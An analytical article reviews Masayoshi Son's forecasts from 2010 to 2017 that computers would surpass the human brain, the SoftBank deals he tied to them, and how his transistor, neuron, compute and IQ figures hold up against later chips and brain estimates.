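# Masayoshi Son's early singularity forecasts, 2010 to 2017

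## What Son predicted, when, and the deals he tied to it

Masayoshi Son (born 1957) is the founder and chief executive of SoftBank, a Japanese technology and investment group. He started the company in 1981 to distribute personal-computer software and took it public in 1994. He expanded it into broadband in 2001 and bought Vodafone's Japanese mobile network in 2006. SoftBank was the first carrier to sell the iPhone in Japan, and in 2013 it bought the American carrier Sprint. Son also held a large stake in Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, and later sold part of it to pay for bigger deals.

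From 2010 onwards, Son told shareholders, customers and investors that computers would overtake the human brain. In the 2017 version that became famous, he predicted that within about 30 years a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000 and the world would reach the singularity.

The word "singularity" long predates Son's use of it. HuffPost's *Softbank's Masayoshi Son Thinks AI Will Be Smarter Than Humans* traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. That attribution rests on a colleague's memory of a conversation with him about accelerating technology. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term its modern sense in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that machines smarter than people would build machines smarter still, and that nobody could predict beforehand what would follow. He expected the means to build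 such machines to exist within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the date at 2045.

Son's slides describe the singularity as the day computers surpass humankind, leaving out the runaway that follows in Vinge's version. They also don't specify whether a machine has to surpass one person or everyone combined. VentureBeat, reporting on Son in 2016, took the threshold to be all human intelligence combined.

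### The dated record

Son made some version of the forecast at least ten times between June 2010 and October 2017. Its content and deadline both changed over that period.

| Date | Venue | Claim | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2010 | "Next 30-Year Vision" talk, Tokyo | Transistors on a chip outnumber brain cells; superintelligent "brain computers" | 2018; within 300 years |
| November 2010 | Wall Street Journal interview | A learning computer with emotion and consciousness | 20 to 30 years (2030–2040) |
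| July 2014 | SoftBank World, a conference for business customers | Transistors outnumber brain cells, then reach 100,000 times their number | 2018; 2040 |
| 30 July 2015 | SoftBank World | AI with an IQ of 10,000; the singularity; 10 billion robots | No year for the first two; 2040 for the robots |
| October 2015 | French-Japanese innovation event, Tokyo | Machine IQ above 10,000 | Within 30 years (2045) |
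| 21 July 2016 | SoftBank World | AI with an IQ of 10,000; the singularity | No year |
| 25 October 2016 | ARM TechCon, Santa Clara | The singularity; a trillion connected devices | 30 years (2046); 20 years (2035) |
| 27 February 2017 | Mobile World Congress, Barcelona | One chip with an IQ of 10,000; the singularity | 30 years (2047) |
| 2017 | SoftBank annual report | The singularity as "the next paradigm shift" | "Within the next few decades" |
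| 25 October 2017 | Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh | AI with an IQ of 10,000; computers surpass brains | About 30 years (2047); "in this century for sure" |

The first of these talks, *SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision* (Son, 2010), lasted two hours and used 133 slides, according to Quartz. Son gave it after the annual shareholders' meeting in the company's thirtieth year. Its boldest predictions were in a chapter headed "World in 300 years from now", and included "extra-intelligence", robots that live alongside people, telepathy and a life expectancy of 200 years. He also introduced the brain computer here, his name for a machine that gathers its own data and writes its own algorithms.

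The 30-year chapter focuses on telecoms and computing. Son predicted that by 2040 a handset costing 30,000 yen would hold 500 billion songs, networks would run at 3 petabits per second instead of 1 gigabit, and a processor would carry 3 quadrillion transistors instead of 3 billion. Students would learn from virtual-reality textbooks and patients would see doctors remotely. The written version of the talk on SoftBank's website mentions artificial intelligence only once in this chapter, as a contributor to a great store of knowledge in the cloud. Son remarked that after the 300-year vision the 30-year one "may seem very realistic".

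In 2010 Son expected superhuman machines well before three centuries had passed, though he did not promise them by 2040. His chapter heading gives only a loose date. Within the chapter, he predicted that chips would pass the brain in transistor count in 2018, and he told the audience, in Quartz's translation, that in 100 years people would rank below amoebas next to a single chip. Three hundred years was the point by which he thought everyone would take brain computers for granted.

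Five months later, Son's timescale seemed much shorter. SiliconANGLE's *Softbank’s Son on the Future of Thinking Machines* (2010) reports that Son told the Wall Street Journal in an interview that a learning computer with enough sensors, memory and a suitable database would "eventually" have real emotion and consciousness. The article adds that such a machine could arrive in 20 to 30 years. That figure comes from the reporter's paraphrase, while "eventually" is Son's quoted word, so it is hard to tell whether Son had changed his mind or two timescales had been merged. Either way, the 30-year figure for thinking machines was in print in 2010, though it was not in his slides.

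Judging by SoftBank's slides, Son added the IQ figure to his forecast between July 2014 and July 2015. SoftBank (2014), a deck from that July's SoftBank World about reviving Japan's economy with cloud computing and robots, includes the 2018 crossing and the 2040 transistor count but doesn't mention IQ or the singularity. The deck for 30 July 2015 includes both (SoftBank, 2015). It shows a bell curve of human IQ, with the average at 100, Einstein at 190 and Leonardo da Vinci at 205. The next slide extends the scale to an artificial intelligence at 10,000, and small bracketed text under the number reads *sōtei*, Japanese for "assumed". Son was therefore using the figure, and labelling it an assumption, more than a year and a half before the Barcelona speech that made it famous. The label was still there in July 2016, but press reports of the later speeches leave it out.

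Neither SoftBank World deck gives a year for the IQ of 10,000 or for the singularity. In October 2015, at a Tokyo event attended by the French prime minister, Manuel Valls, Son estimated that within 30 years machines would have hardware a million times more powerful than the brain and an IQ above 10,000, according to Ubergizmo. A year later, at a press briefing before the chip designer ARM's developer conference, he said of the singularity, "I think it is coming into reality in the next 30 years."

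From then on, Son kept placing the singularity about thirty years away, so the implied date moved from 2045 in October 2015 to 2046 in October 2016 and 2047 in Barcelona. His hardware dates stayed fixed. His slides in 2010, 2014 and 2016 all put the crossing at 2018 and the figure of 3 quadrillion transistors at 2040. That forecast was a line on a chart, and anyone could check it against the calendar. SoftBank had adopted thirty years as the planning period for its anniversary before Son used it for machine intelligence, and his singularity forecast may owe as much to that as to any calculation.

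Son's last statement of the period supports this looser reading. In Riyadh in October 2017, he repeated that AI would have an IQ of 10,000 in about 30 years. But he said computers were going to surpass brains "in this century for sure", which allowed for any date up to 2100. *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years* (Liao, 2017) takes the quotation from the American broadcaster CNBC. By 2023 he had shortened his forecast sharply. In its message to investors that year, SoftBank said the singularity would arrive "within the next decade".

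### A trillion devices

Son combined his singularity forecast in one argument with a forecast about the Internet of Things, the everyday objects that chips and sensors connect to the internet. At ARM TechCon he compared the present to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal species about 500 million years ago, which he attributed to the first creatures with eyes. He argued that sensors had developed the brain and that connected devices would do the same for AI. VentureBeat reported him as saying that a trillion devices would gather "all kinds of data" and that superintelligence would come from that data.

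The trillion on SoftBank's published slides is a running total of devices for 2016 to 2035. The same chart shows 275 billion devices connected in 2035, up from 4.6 billion in 2015. Fifteen months earlier, Son had shown customers a chart that reached 10 trillion devices in 2040, more than a thousand for every person on Earth. For both charts to be right, the number of connected devices would have to grow about 36-fold between 2035 and 2040. SoftBank based the first chart on Cisco's data and the second mainly on Ericsson's, then extended both by many years itself.

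In Barcelona the trillion became a sales forecast for one company. ARM had sold 100 billion chips in its 30-year history and expected to sell as many again in four years, VentureBeat (2017) reported, and Son expected a trillion over the next 20. (ARM designs chips and licenses the designs; other firms make them.)

### What reporters added

Most people know Son's forecast from his Barcelona speech, but reports of the speech disagree on almost every number. The best-known example is the year 2047. Sabin, in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*, puts it in her headline and attributes it to Son, as HuffPost does. But in every passage she quotes, Son says "30 years". Reporters added the 30 years to 2017, which made a round figure look like a calculated date.

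The Drum's *Softbank CEO at MWC* (2017) reports Son's prediction that the chips in our shoes will be smarter than our brains in 20 years. Sabin quotes what is plainly the same sentence with 30, and The Japan Times and Total Telecom (2017) also give three decades. The 20 is probably a slip, perhaps taken from the forecast for ARM's chips. The Drum also reports that ARM shipped about a trillion chips in 2016 alone, but ARM's own figure for 2015 was 14.8 billion. Sabin lengthened the robot forecast to 30 years, in line with everything else, whereas Son's slides and the Reuters report in Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017) had 10 billion robots by 2040.

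Some reports misstate how far Son predicted computers would exceed human intelligence. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, wrote that a computer would have 1,000 times the IQ of the average human, but Son's own figures were 10,000 for the computer and 100 for the human, which is 100 times.

An earlier confusion dates from July 2016, when Bloomberg reported that advanced AI was possible as early as 2018. The slides SoftBank published from that month's SoftBank World give 2018 as the year when transistors on a chip outnumber brain cells, and they give no year for the singularity. Readers who saw only the Bloomberg report would have thought the forecast had failed within two years.

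CNN (2023) made the opposite error, reporting that Son had spoken of the singularity for some years but was only now giving a timeline. He had been giving one since at least October 2016, and had used the word "singularity" when he did.

### The deals, and the question of motive

Son tied three investments to the forecast. The largest single purchase was ARM, whose designs are in more than 95% of smartphones. SoftBank announced the $32 billion deal in July 2016 and completed it that September. The Vision Fund, a technology fund that SoftBank set up with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, followed in October. SoftBank also put $1 billion into OneWeb, a satellite company that planned to cover the globe from orbit. Son argued that ground-based mobile masts would be inadequate for the singularity era because obstacles block their signals and they don't reach remote places.

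He explicitly presented his forecast as the reason for his investments. "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM," he told the Barcelona audience. At the October briefing, he had called the Vision Fund's $100 billion "an interesting size of ammunition".

The timing supports the view that Son's forecast motivated him to buy ARM. His slides included the curve comparing transistors with brain cells six years before he bought the chip designer. To raise the cash, he sold his stakes in two game companies, Supercell and GungHo, and some of his Alibaba shares, none of which he had wanted to sell. SoftBank's own shares fell by about 10% when Tokyo first traded on the news. The fall shows that the purchase was unpopular with investors, but it is weak evidence about Son's motive, since they may have disliked the price or SoftBank's debt and had no view on the singularity. Two days later, Son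 opened his talk at SoftBank World with the singularity, then presented ARM as the company that would lead the next paradigm shift. He could have given that talk out of conviction or to defend an unpopular deal.

Son also put the phone business ahead of ARM when he had to choose between them. He said in October 2016 that he had wanted ARM for more than a decade but could not afford it, and had bought the mobile network Sprint instead, hoping to merge it with T-Mobile. Sprint had little apparent connection to superintelligence.

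The case that the forecast was a sales pitch is stronger for the Vision Fund. The Kurzweil Library's *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity* (2017) cites TechCrunch's observation that the fund had apparently not reached its $100 billion target at the time of the Barcelona speech, and that Son used the keynote to pitch for more partners. This is consistent with Son's own statement that he was in a hurry "to aggregate the cash, to invest". He repeated the forecast that October at an investment conference in Saudi Arabia, which had pledged $45 billion, more than any other backer.

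The Shashi's *Forming the SoftBank Vision Fund (2017)*, a corporate history, goes further and describes the fund as mainly a way to become one of the world's largest investors with other people's capital, with AI a secondary matter. It puts the outside money at roughly three times SoftBank's own, which looks somewhat high. Investors had committed just over $93 billion at the first closing in May 2017, including up to $28 billion from SoftBank, according to the company's stock-exchange filing, *「ソフトバンク・ビジョン・ファンド」の初回クロージング完了に関するお知らせ* (2017). On those figures, outside money was about 2.3 times SoftBank's, which still left most of the risk with others. In the press release carried by Business Wire, SoftBank also gave a more modest reason for the fund than Son did on stage, saying that the "next stage of the Information Revolution" needed long-term investment on an unprecedented scale.

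In the strategy chapter of his 2010 talk, which press accounts of the singularity tend to skip, Son told shareholders, "We are not futurists," according to SoftBank's written version. He said the point was to carry out the vision, not to predict the future accurately. That meant making SoftBank one of the world's ten most valuable companies and building a group of 5,000 firms, in which it would mostly hold stakes of 20% to 40%. The plan roughly describes the Vision Fund of seven years later, and it does not depend on superintelligence. When the old slides resurfaced in October 2017, Fortune (2017) used them to explain how Son saw the world. The same day, a Reuters column called him "a one-man bubble-maker". By then he was aiming to invest in more than 1,000 companies over a decade.

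The line about futurists can support either side. In it, Son admits that the forecast was meant to direct a business, so its use in fundraising is no surprise. The line also means that his purchases are a better guide to his beliefs than his speeches.

The deals fitted the forecast to varying degrees. By October 2017, Quartz reported, SoftBank had stakes in the ride-hailing companies Grab, Ola, Didi and 99 and was close to putting nearly $10 billion into Uber. It had also backed WeWork, which rents out office space, and Slack, which makes workplace messaging software. Quartz argued, roughly, that ride-hailing firms collect the kind of data an AI would need. That argument is much harder to make for office rental. Apart from ARM, the holding that fitted the forecast best was Nvidia, a maker of graphics chips. SoftBank sold that stake in 2019 after about two years, although Son had told reporters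 at the October 2016 briefing that his horizon was 20 or 50 years, not five.

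## Son's case that chips would outgrow the brain, and how the numbers held up

Son's hardware forecast compared the number of transistors on a chip with the number of cells in a brain. A transistor is a tiny on-off switch, and chip makers put billions of them on silicon. In SoftBank's written version of the 2010 talk, Son said that current in a computer either flows or doesn't. He said brain cells have "exactly the same mechanism" because their synapses (the junctions where one nerve cell signals to the next) also work by "on or off". If transistors and brain cells are alike, counting them is a fair way to compare a chip with a brain.

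Son put the number of cells in the human cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, at about 30 billion. He predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would pass that figure in 2018, citing Moore's law, the observation that the number doubles about every two years (often quoted as 18 months). His slides showed the count rising on the same curve from 3 billion in 2010 to 3 quadrillion (3 × 10¹⁵) in 2040. After 100 years, a chip would have 10²⁰ times as many transistors as the brain has cells, and after 300 years, 10⁶⁰ times as many. Beside these figures, the slides listed cell counts of one for an amoeba, a million for an insect, 8 billion for a chimpanzee and 30 billion for a person.

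Son said in advance that a slip of several years would be "within the margin of error", and that computers would far exceed the brain even if they never reached the 100-year figure. His point about timing is reasonable, because when a quantity doubles every two years, an error of a factor of two in either count moves the crossing by only two years.

### The doubling times

A rise from 3 billion to 3 quadrillion is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, which over 30 years means one every 18 months. The figures for later centuries follow from the same rule, since a millionfold increase every 30 years compounds to a factor of 10²⁰ in 100 years and 10⁶⁰ in 300.

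The 2018 date doesn't fit the rule of doubling every 18 months. Tenfold growth in eight years needs a doubling only every 29 months, and at the 18-month rate chips would reach the 30 billion mark in about 2015. Because the forecast growth is so slow up to 2018, it has to be faster afterwards, and a 100,000-fold rise in the 22 years to 2040 needs a doubling every 16 months.

One possible explanation for the kink, though this is a guess, is that Son kept an old date based on two-year doublings and added a 2040 figure based on 18-month ones. He said he had done the same calculation 20 years earlier and that the answer hadn't changed. Intel's 80486, a leading processor of 1989, had about 1.2 million transistors, and doubling that every two years gives 30 billion in 2018.

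Son's own historical evidence also points to a slower pace. He told shareholders that the number of calculations a given sum could buy had risen 3.5 quadrillion times in 100 years, which is a doubling every 23 months. At that rate, the number would rise about 46,000-fold in 30 years, not a millionfold. However, growth had sped up over the century, and he could have made that point in reply.

The 300-year figure implies some 3 × 10⁷⁰ transistors on one chip. The Earth contains roughly 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ atoms, so that is about 2 × 10²⁰ transistors for every atom in the planet. Even the 100-year chip, at one silicon atom per transistor, would be a solid block of about 60 cubic metres. In his slides, Son calls these long-range numbers a "hypothesis" and refers to "computer elements" instead of transistors, which allows for some other technology, but that technology would also have to be made of matter.

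Reporters often confused two of Son's multiples. He predicted that a 2040 chip would have a million times as many transistors as a 2010 chip, and 100,000 times as many as the brain has cells. The 2010 slides give both figures, but SoftBank's July 2016 slides print only "1 million times", on a chart that also marks the human brain, which made the two easy to confuse. The millionfold figure that Ubergizmo reported in 2015 probably came from the same mistake. David Goldman, writing for CNN's business site, gave the 2040 multiple as 100, probably a misreading of "100k", and the 2300 multiple as 1060, which is 10⁶⁰ without the superscript. Total Telecom reported 30 times. Architosh's *ARM says “Brain Cells” in Chips Will Surpass Neurons in Humans* described the 30 billion as neural connections, which are thousands of times more numerous than neurons.

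### Moravec's version of the argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a more careful case in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), twelve years before Son's talk. He compared the work that brains and computers do instead of counting their parts. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its function and robot vision programs already did something similar.

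The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec forecast from the falling price of computing that machines costing perhaps $1,000 would reach that level in the 2020s.

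Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power in two ways. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because nobody had measured the share Kasparov used. The second check was based on memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so this implies 100 million MIPS, which matches his estimate. However, one byte per synapse is also an assumption.

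Moravec first used a method close to Son's. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared it with switching in circuits and got about 10¹² operations a second. In the mid-1980s he turned to the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. Son's 2010 comparison was cruder than the one Moravec had given up some 25 years before, because it counted switches but ignored how fast they switch.

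### What the chips did

Whether the 2018 forecast came true depends on what counts as a chip. A die is a single piece of silicon, and manufacturing equipment limits it to a little over 800 square millimetres. A package joins several dies so that they work as one processor. A wafer is the whole silicon disc from which manufacturers normally cut many dies. Son labelled the 3 billion figure "CPU" in his slides, so he meant processors, not memory. The figure matches Nvidia's largest graphics processors of 2010, so Nvidia's later chips are a fair test of the forecast.

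In December 2018 Nvidia's top processor was the V100, with 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres (Larkin, 2018, *NVIDIA Volta Architecture*). AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* had called it the biggest graphics processor the company could get away with. The largest die at the end of that year therefore had about 70% of the transistors Son had predicted. In 2019 Amazon's Graviton2 server processor reached about 30 billion, and a multi-die server processor from AMD reached 39.5 billion. Nvidia's next large die, in 2020, had 54 billion. Son's forecast was a year or two early, which was well within the margin he had allowed himself.

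The start-up Cerebras sold the whole wafer as a single chip. Its first model, which AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* dates to August 2019, had 1.2 trillion transistors, 40 times Son's threshold. It had 57 times the area of the V100 but packed its transistors no more densely. Counting memory chips would have made the forecast pointless, because Toshiba was already selling a stack of flash memory with 128 billion transistors in 2007, three years before Son's talk.

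The largest mainstream processor of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell package, had 208 billion transistors. Its 2026 successor, Rubin, has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a dual-die design, so each main die has at most about 168 billion. Rubin's attached memory adds another 2.5 trillion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* gives 4 trillion for the company's latest wafer-sized chip, the same count ServeTheHome lists for the previous model.

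| What counts as a chip | First at or past 30 billion | Largest by 2026 | Doubling time needed to reach 3 quadrillion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single processor die | 2019 | About 168 billion | 12 months |
| Package of several dies | 2019 | 336 billion | 13 months |
| Whole wafer | 2019 | 4 trillion | 18 months |
| Stack of flash memory | 2007 or earlier | 5.3 trillion (2022) | 24 months, counting from 2022 |

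Transistor counts rose 112-fold in 16 years, from 3 billion in 2010 to Rubin's 336 billion, which is a doubling every 28 months. Son's slides required almost exactly that pace up to 2018, but a doubling every 16 months after that. If packages keep doubling every 28 months, the largest in 2040 will have about 21 trillion transistors, roughly 1/140 of his forecast. Measured from the V100 in 2018, the doubling time is 24 months, which would lead to about 43 trillion, still only 1/70 of his forecast. Some of that faster growth came from putting two dies in one package, which has its own limits.

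The wafer is closer to Son's projected trend than any other processor, but it can't get any bigger, and its transistor count has only slightly more than tripled since 2019.

Son's 2040 chip also faces a physical obstacle. If its 3 quadrillion transistors were spread in one flat layer over a die the size of the V100, each would have fewer than two surface atoms. A chip that size would have to stack its transistors in a great many layers, as flash memory already does. SiliconANGLE reports that a full rack of Rubin and its companion chips has 220 trillion transistors, so Son's chip would have about as many as 14 racks of 2026 equipment.

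### Whether a transistor is worth a neuron

*The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the cerebrum. Three studies of the cortex found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, with individual brains ranging from 7.2 to 32 billion. Son's figure of 30 billion is near the top of the range for the cortex and about a third of the average for the whole brain.

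Even the widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces it to a 2009 study of four men's brains, a sample that supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five women's brains, using the same technique, gave 61 to 73 billion. Goriely, a mathematician, found no clear explanation for the difference.

None of this weakens Son's case much, because a wrong cell count moves the date by a few years, as he said. The V100 already had more than 16 billion transistors in 2017, enough to pass the lower neuron count. The first packages passed the higher count of 86 billion in 2022, and single dies did so around 2024.

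A much bigger problem is that Son counted cells, even though he said the on-off switching happens at the synapses. Synapse totals are rough. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies half the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, and both inputs vary widely between brains and counting methods. With Moravec's 100 trillion synapses as the target, Rubin falls short by a factor of about 300. Chips would reach that target around 2033 on Son's own curve, or around 2045 at the measured 28-month doubling pace.

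A synapse also has more states than on and off. At Moravec's estimate of one byte per synapse, storing the brain's connections takes about 800 trillion transistors in ordinary computer memory, which uses one transistor per bit, or nearly 5 quadrillion in the faster memory built into processors, which uses six. The 3 quadrillion transistors forecast for 2040 would therefore have room for about one brain, rather than the 100,000 Son had predicted.

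A neuron does much more than a switch. Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second, but he was counting on efficient programs that would imitate groups of about a thousand neurons together. In 2021 the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that artificial neural networks needed five to eight layers to copy a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron.

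Son left out transistors' advantage in speed. They can switch about a billion times a second. Counting parts therefore understates what both the brain and the chip can do, and a fair comparison has to use the work each can do in a second.

The fullest attempt at an estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. He found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites a similar range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Carlsmith is a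 philosopher by training, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, divided among 86 billion neurons, gives about 12,000 each. The V100 performed 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 21 billion transistors, or about 6,000 each. On that estimate, a transistor on a leading AI chip in 2018 performed roughly half as many operations a second as a neuron, so Son was off by a factor of about two when he equated them. He was close by luck, since his reason for equating them was wrong, the ratio changes with every generation of chips, and Carlsmith's range allows anything from about 100 to a million operations a second per neuron.

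Son's date holds up fairly well after the change of unit. The V100 matched Moravec's 10¹⁴ in 2017 and cost about $10,000, by Carlsmith's estimate. Nvidia's H100 reached about 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's central figure, in 2022, so if that figure is right, Son was about four years early. Rubin's 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁶, is 50 times the central figure and half the top of Carlsmith's range, though only with very coarse 4-bit numbers. If the true figure is 10²¹, which is unlikely, matching one brain would take 20,000 Rubins.

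The forecast for 2040 also looks better when measured in operations per second than in transistors. A chip 100,000 times as powerful as the brain would need to run at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so chip speeds would have to double every 15 months, starting from Rubin. Nvidia's leading chips have doubled in speed about once a year since the V100. But much of that gain came from using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and there is little room to reduce precision further.

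A single chip still has far less memory than the brain. Rubin has 288 gigabytes, and Moravec's estimate for the brain is about 350 times that. Carlsmith's figures assume that a machine has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy.

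## Whether more hardware brings intelligence, and how soon

Matching the brain's cell count would not by itself make a chip think, so Son's argument needed a second step. In 2010 that step was the "brain computer", which would gather data and write its own algorithms. An ordinary computer has a processor and a memory, a design named after von Neumann, and does only the calculations someone has programmed. Son called the brain computer's data "knowledge" and its algorithms "wisdom". According to SoftBank's written version of the talk, he thought the data collection had already begun with the search engines of Yahoo and Google. He did not explain how a computer would program itself.

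Son was still right about the direction. Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the network gives good answers. Nobody writes the rules the network ends up following, which is close to a machine acquiring its own algorithms. But Son expected an "entirely new and different" kind of computer, and neural networks run as software on processors with separate memory, the design he thought brain computers would no longer use.

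According to Ubergizmo's account of his October 2015 talk in Tokyo, Son accepted that computing power does not translate linearly into intelligence, but thought there was a good chance that software would improve alongside the hardware. The article adds "at least, that's the hope", without making clear whether the hope was Son's or the reporter's. His forecast therefore depended on software as well as hardware. Son had a chart with dates for the hardware, but the article's only evidence for the software was three years of fast progress in machine learning, such as programs that recognised a car model they had never seen before.

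### Sensors as the eyes of AI

A year later, Son proposed data as the missing ingredient. SoftBank's slides for ARM TechCon show his Cambrian comparison as two matching diagrams. In the machine version, an AI replaces the brain, connected devices replace the eyes, and the cars, drones and robots that the AI moves replace the body. SoftBank forecast in the slides that data traffic from these devices would grow about 2,450-fold between 2015 and 2035, to 2.3 zettabytes (2.3 × 10²¹ bytes) a month.

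The analogy leaves out natural selection. Eyes gave animals more to process, but brains improved over millions of years because animals with better brains left more offspring. Sensors supply only the input. In AI, the training procedure plays the role of natural selection, and Son takes that procedure for granted in his diagrams.

His own evidence didn't come from connected devices either. One slide shows AI recognising images correctly 96.4% of the time, compared with 94.9% for people. The slide draws on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web that researchers had people label. Another slide cites AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go after studying human games and playing against itself.

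Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mainly from text that people wrote. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models that combined published model designs with public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computing needed for a given test result by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The better data came from wider scrapes of the web and more careful filtering. Son was right that data would feed AI, but he was wrong about which kind. Sensor readings may yet matter more for robots and cars, which have to deal with the physical world.

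### Algorithms against hardware

The main rival to Son's view is that better methods determine how fast AI improves. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress, which means getting more from the same amount of computing, had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

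In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards good answers.

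Patel and Han's figures suggest the same. If their two factors multiply, the saving is about 44-fold in six years, while transistor counts that double every 28 months grow only about sixfold in that time. However, their models were tiny, using at most 10¹⁹ operations each, and their tests were easy.

Hardware still matters a lot in this account. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms would therefore have been small without the extra chips, and nobody can cleanly separate the two contributions.

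Son's larger omission was the computing needed to train a mind, since he counted only the parts needed to run one. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses a hundred times as many. A single Nvidia Rubin chip would need more than 60 years to finish such a run, even at its top speed with 4-bit numbers. Companies instead spread the work over thousands of chips and can buy more, so the number of transistors on one chip is a poor guide to when capable AI will arrive.

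The large models of 2026 run in data centres, and people reach them over a network. Son's 2010 talk was closer to this than his 2017 speech in Barcelona, where he put the intelligence on a single chip and joked, as Pressman reported, "We will be less than our shoes." In 2010 he had imagined chips in shoes and glasses that connected to the great store of knowledge in the cloud.

### An IQ of 10,000

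An IQ score shows how a person ranks against other people. Test publishers give a test to a few thousand people, set the average at 100 and scale the results so that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About 2% of people score 130 or higher, which is at least two standard deviations above the average. The scale has no true zero and no unit of intelligence, so a score of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 70.

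An IQ score of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the average. If scores followed the bell curve that far, about one person in 10⁹⁴⁶⁰⁰ would reach it. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even the human scores on Son's slides are higher than a test can measure. Leonardo's 205 is seven standard deviations above the average, or one person in 780 billion, which is nearly 100 times the world's population. Einstein's 190 is about one in a billion. Leonardo died almost four centuries before the first modern intelligence test, so his score is a guess. In its July 2016 deck, SoftBank replaced Einstein with Galileo, at 185, and again gave no calculation for the 10,000.

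Early testers did define IQ as a ratio, a child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. By that rule, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have a mental age of 1,000, which is also meaningless.

Son probably chose a round number for the IQ figure rather than working it out from his hardware forecast. In October 2015 he predicted hardware a million times as powerful as the brain but an IQ only 100 times the average, so he didn't scale the two in proportion.

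Read charitably, Son meant the IQ of 10,000 as a figure of speech for a gap too wide to comprehend. His label "assumed" and his remark about people ranking below amoebas support this reading. If it is right, it doesn't matter whether the figure is 1,000 or 100,000. But this part of the forecast is untestable, because no observation in 2047 could show that a machine had an IQ of 10,000 instead of 5,000. The number also sounds like a measurement, and reporters such as Pressman did arithmetic with it.

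### Thirty years against the forecasts of the time

Son's date for the singularity was close to Kurzweil's, but they used the word for different events. Kurzweil expected AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with machines by 2045, and he called only the merger the singularity. Son meant the point when computers surpass people, which on Kurzweil's timetable could happen soon after 2029. Son's forecast for that event was therefore well over a decade later than Kurzweil's. The two forecasts nearly agree if the event is instead a computer reaching an IQ of 10,000, since that implies a machine far beyond human level.

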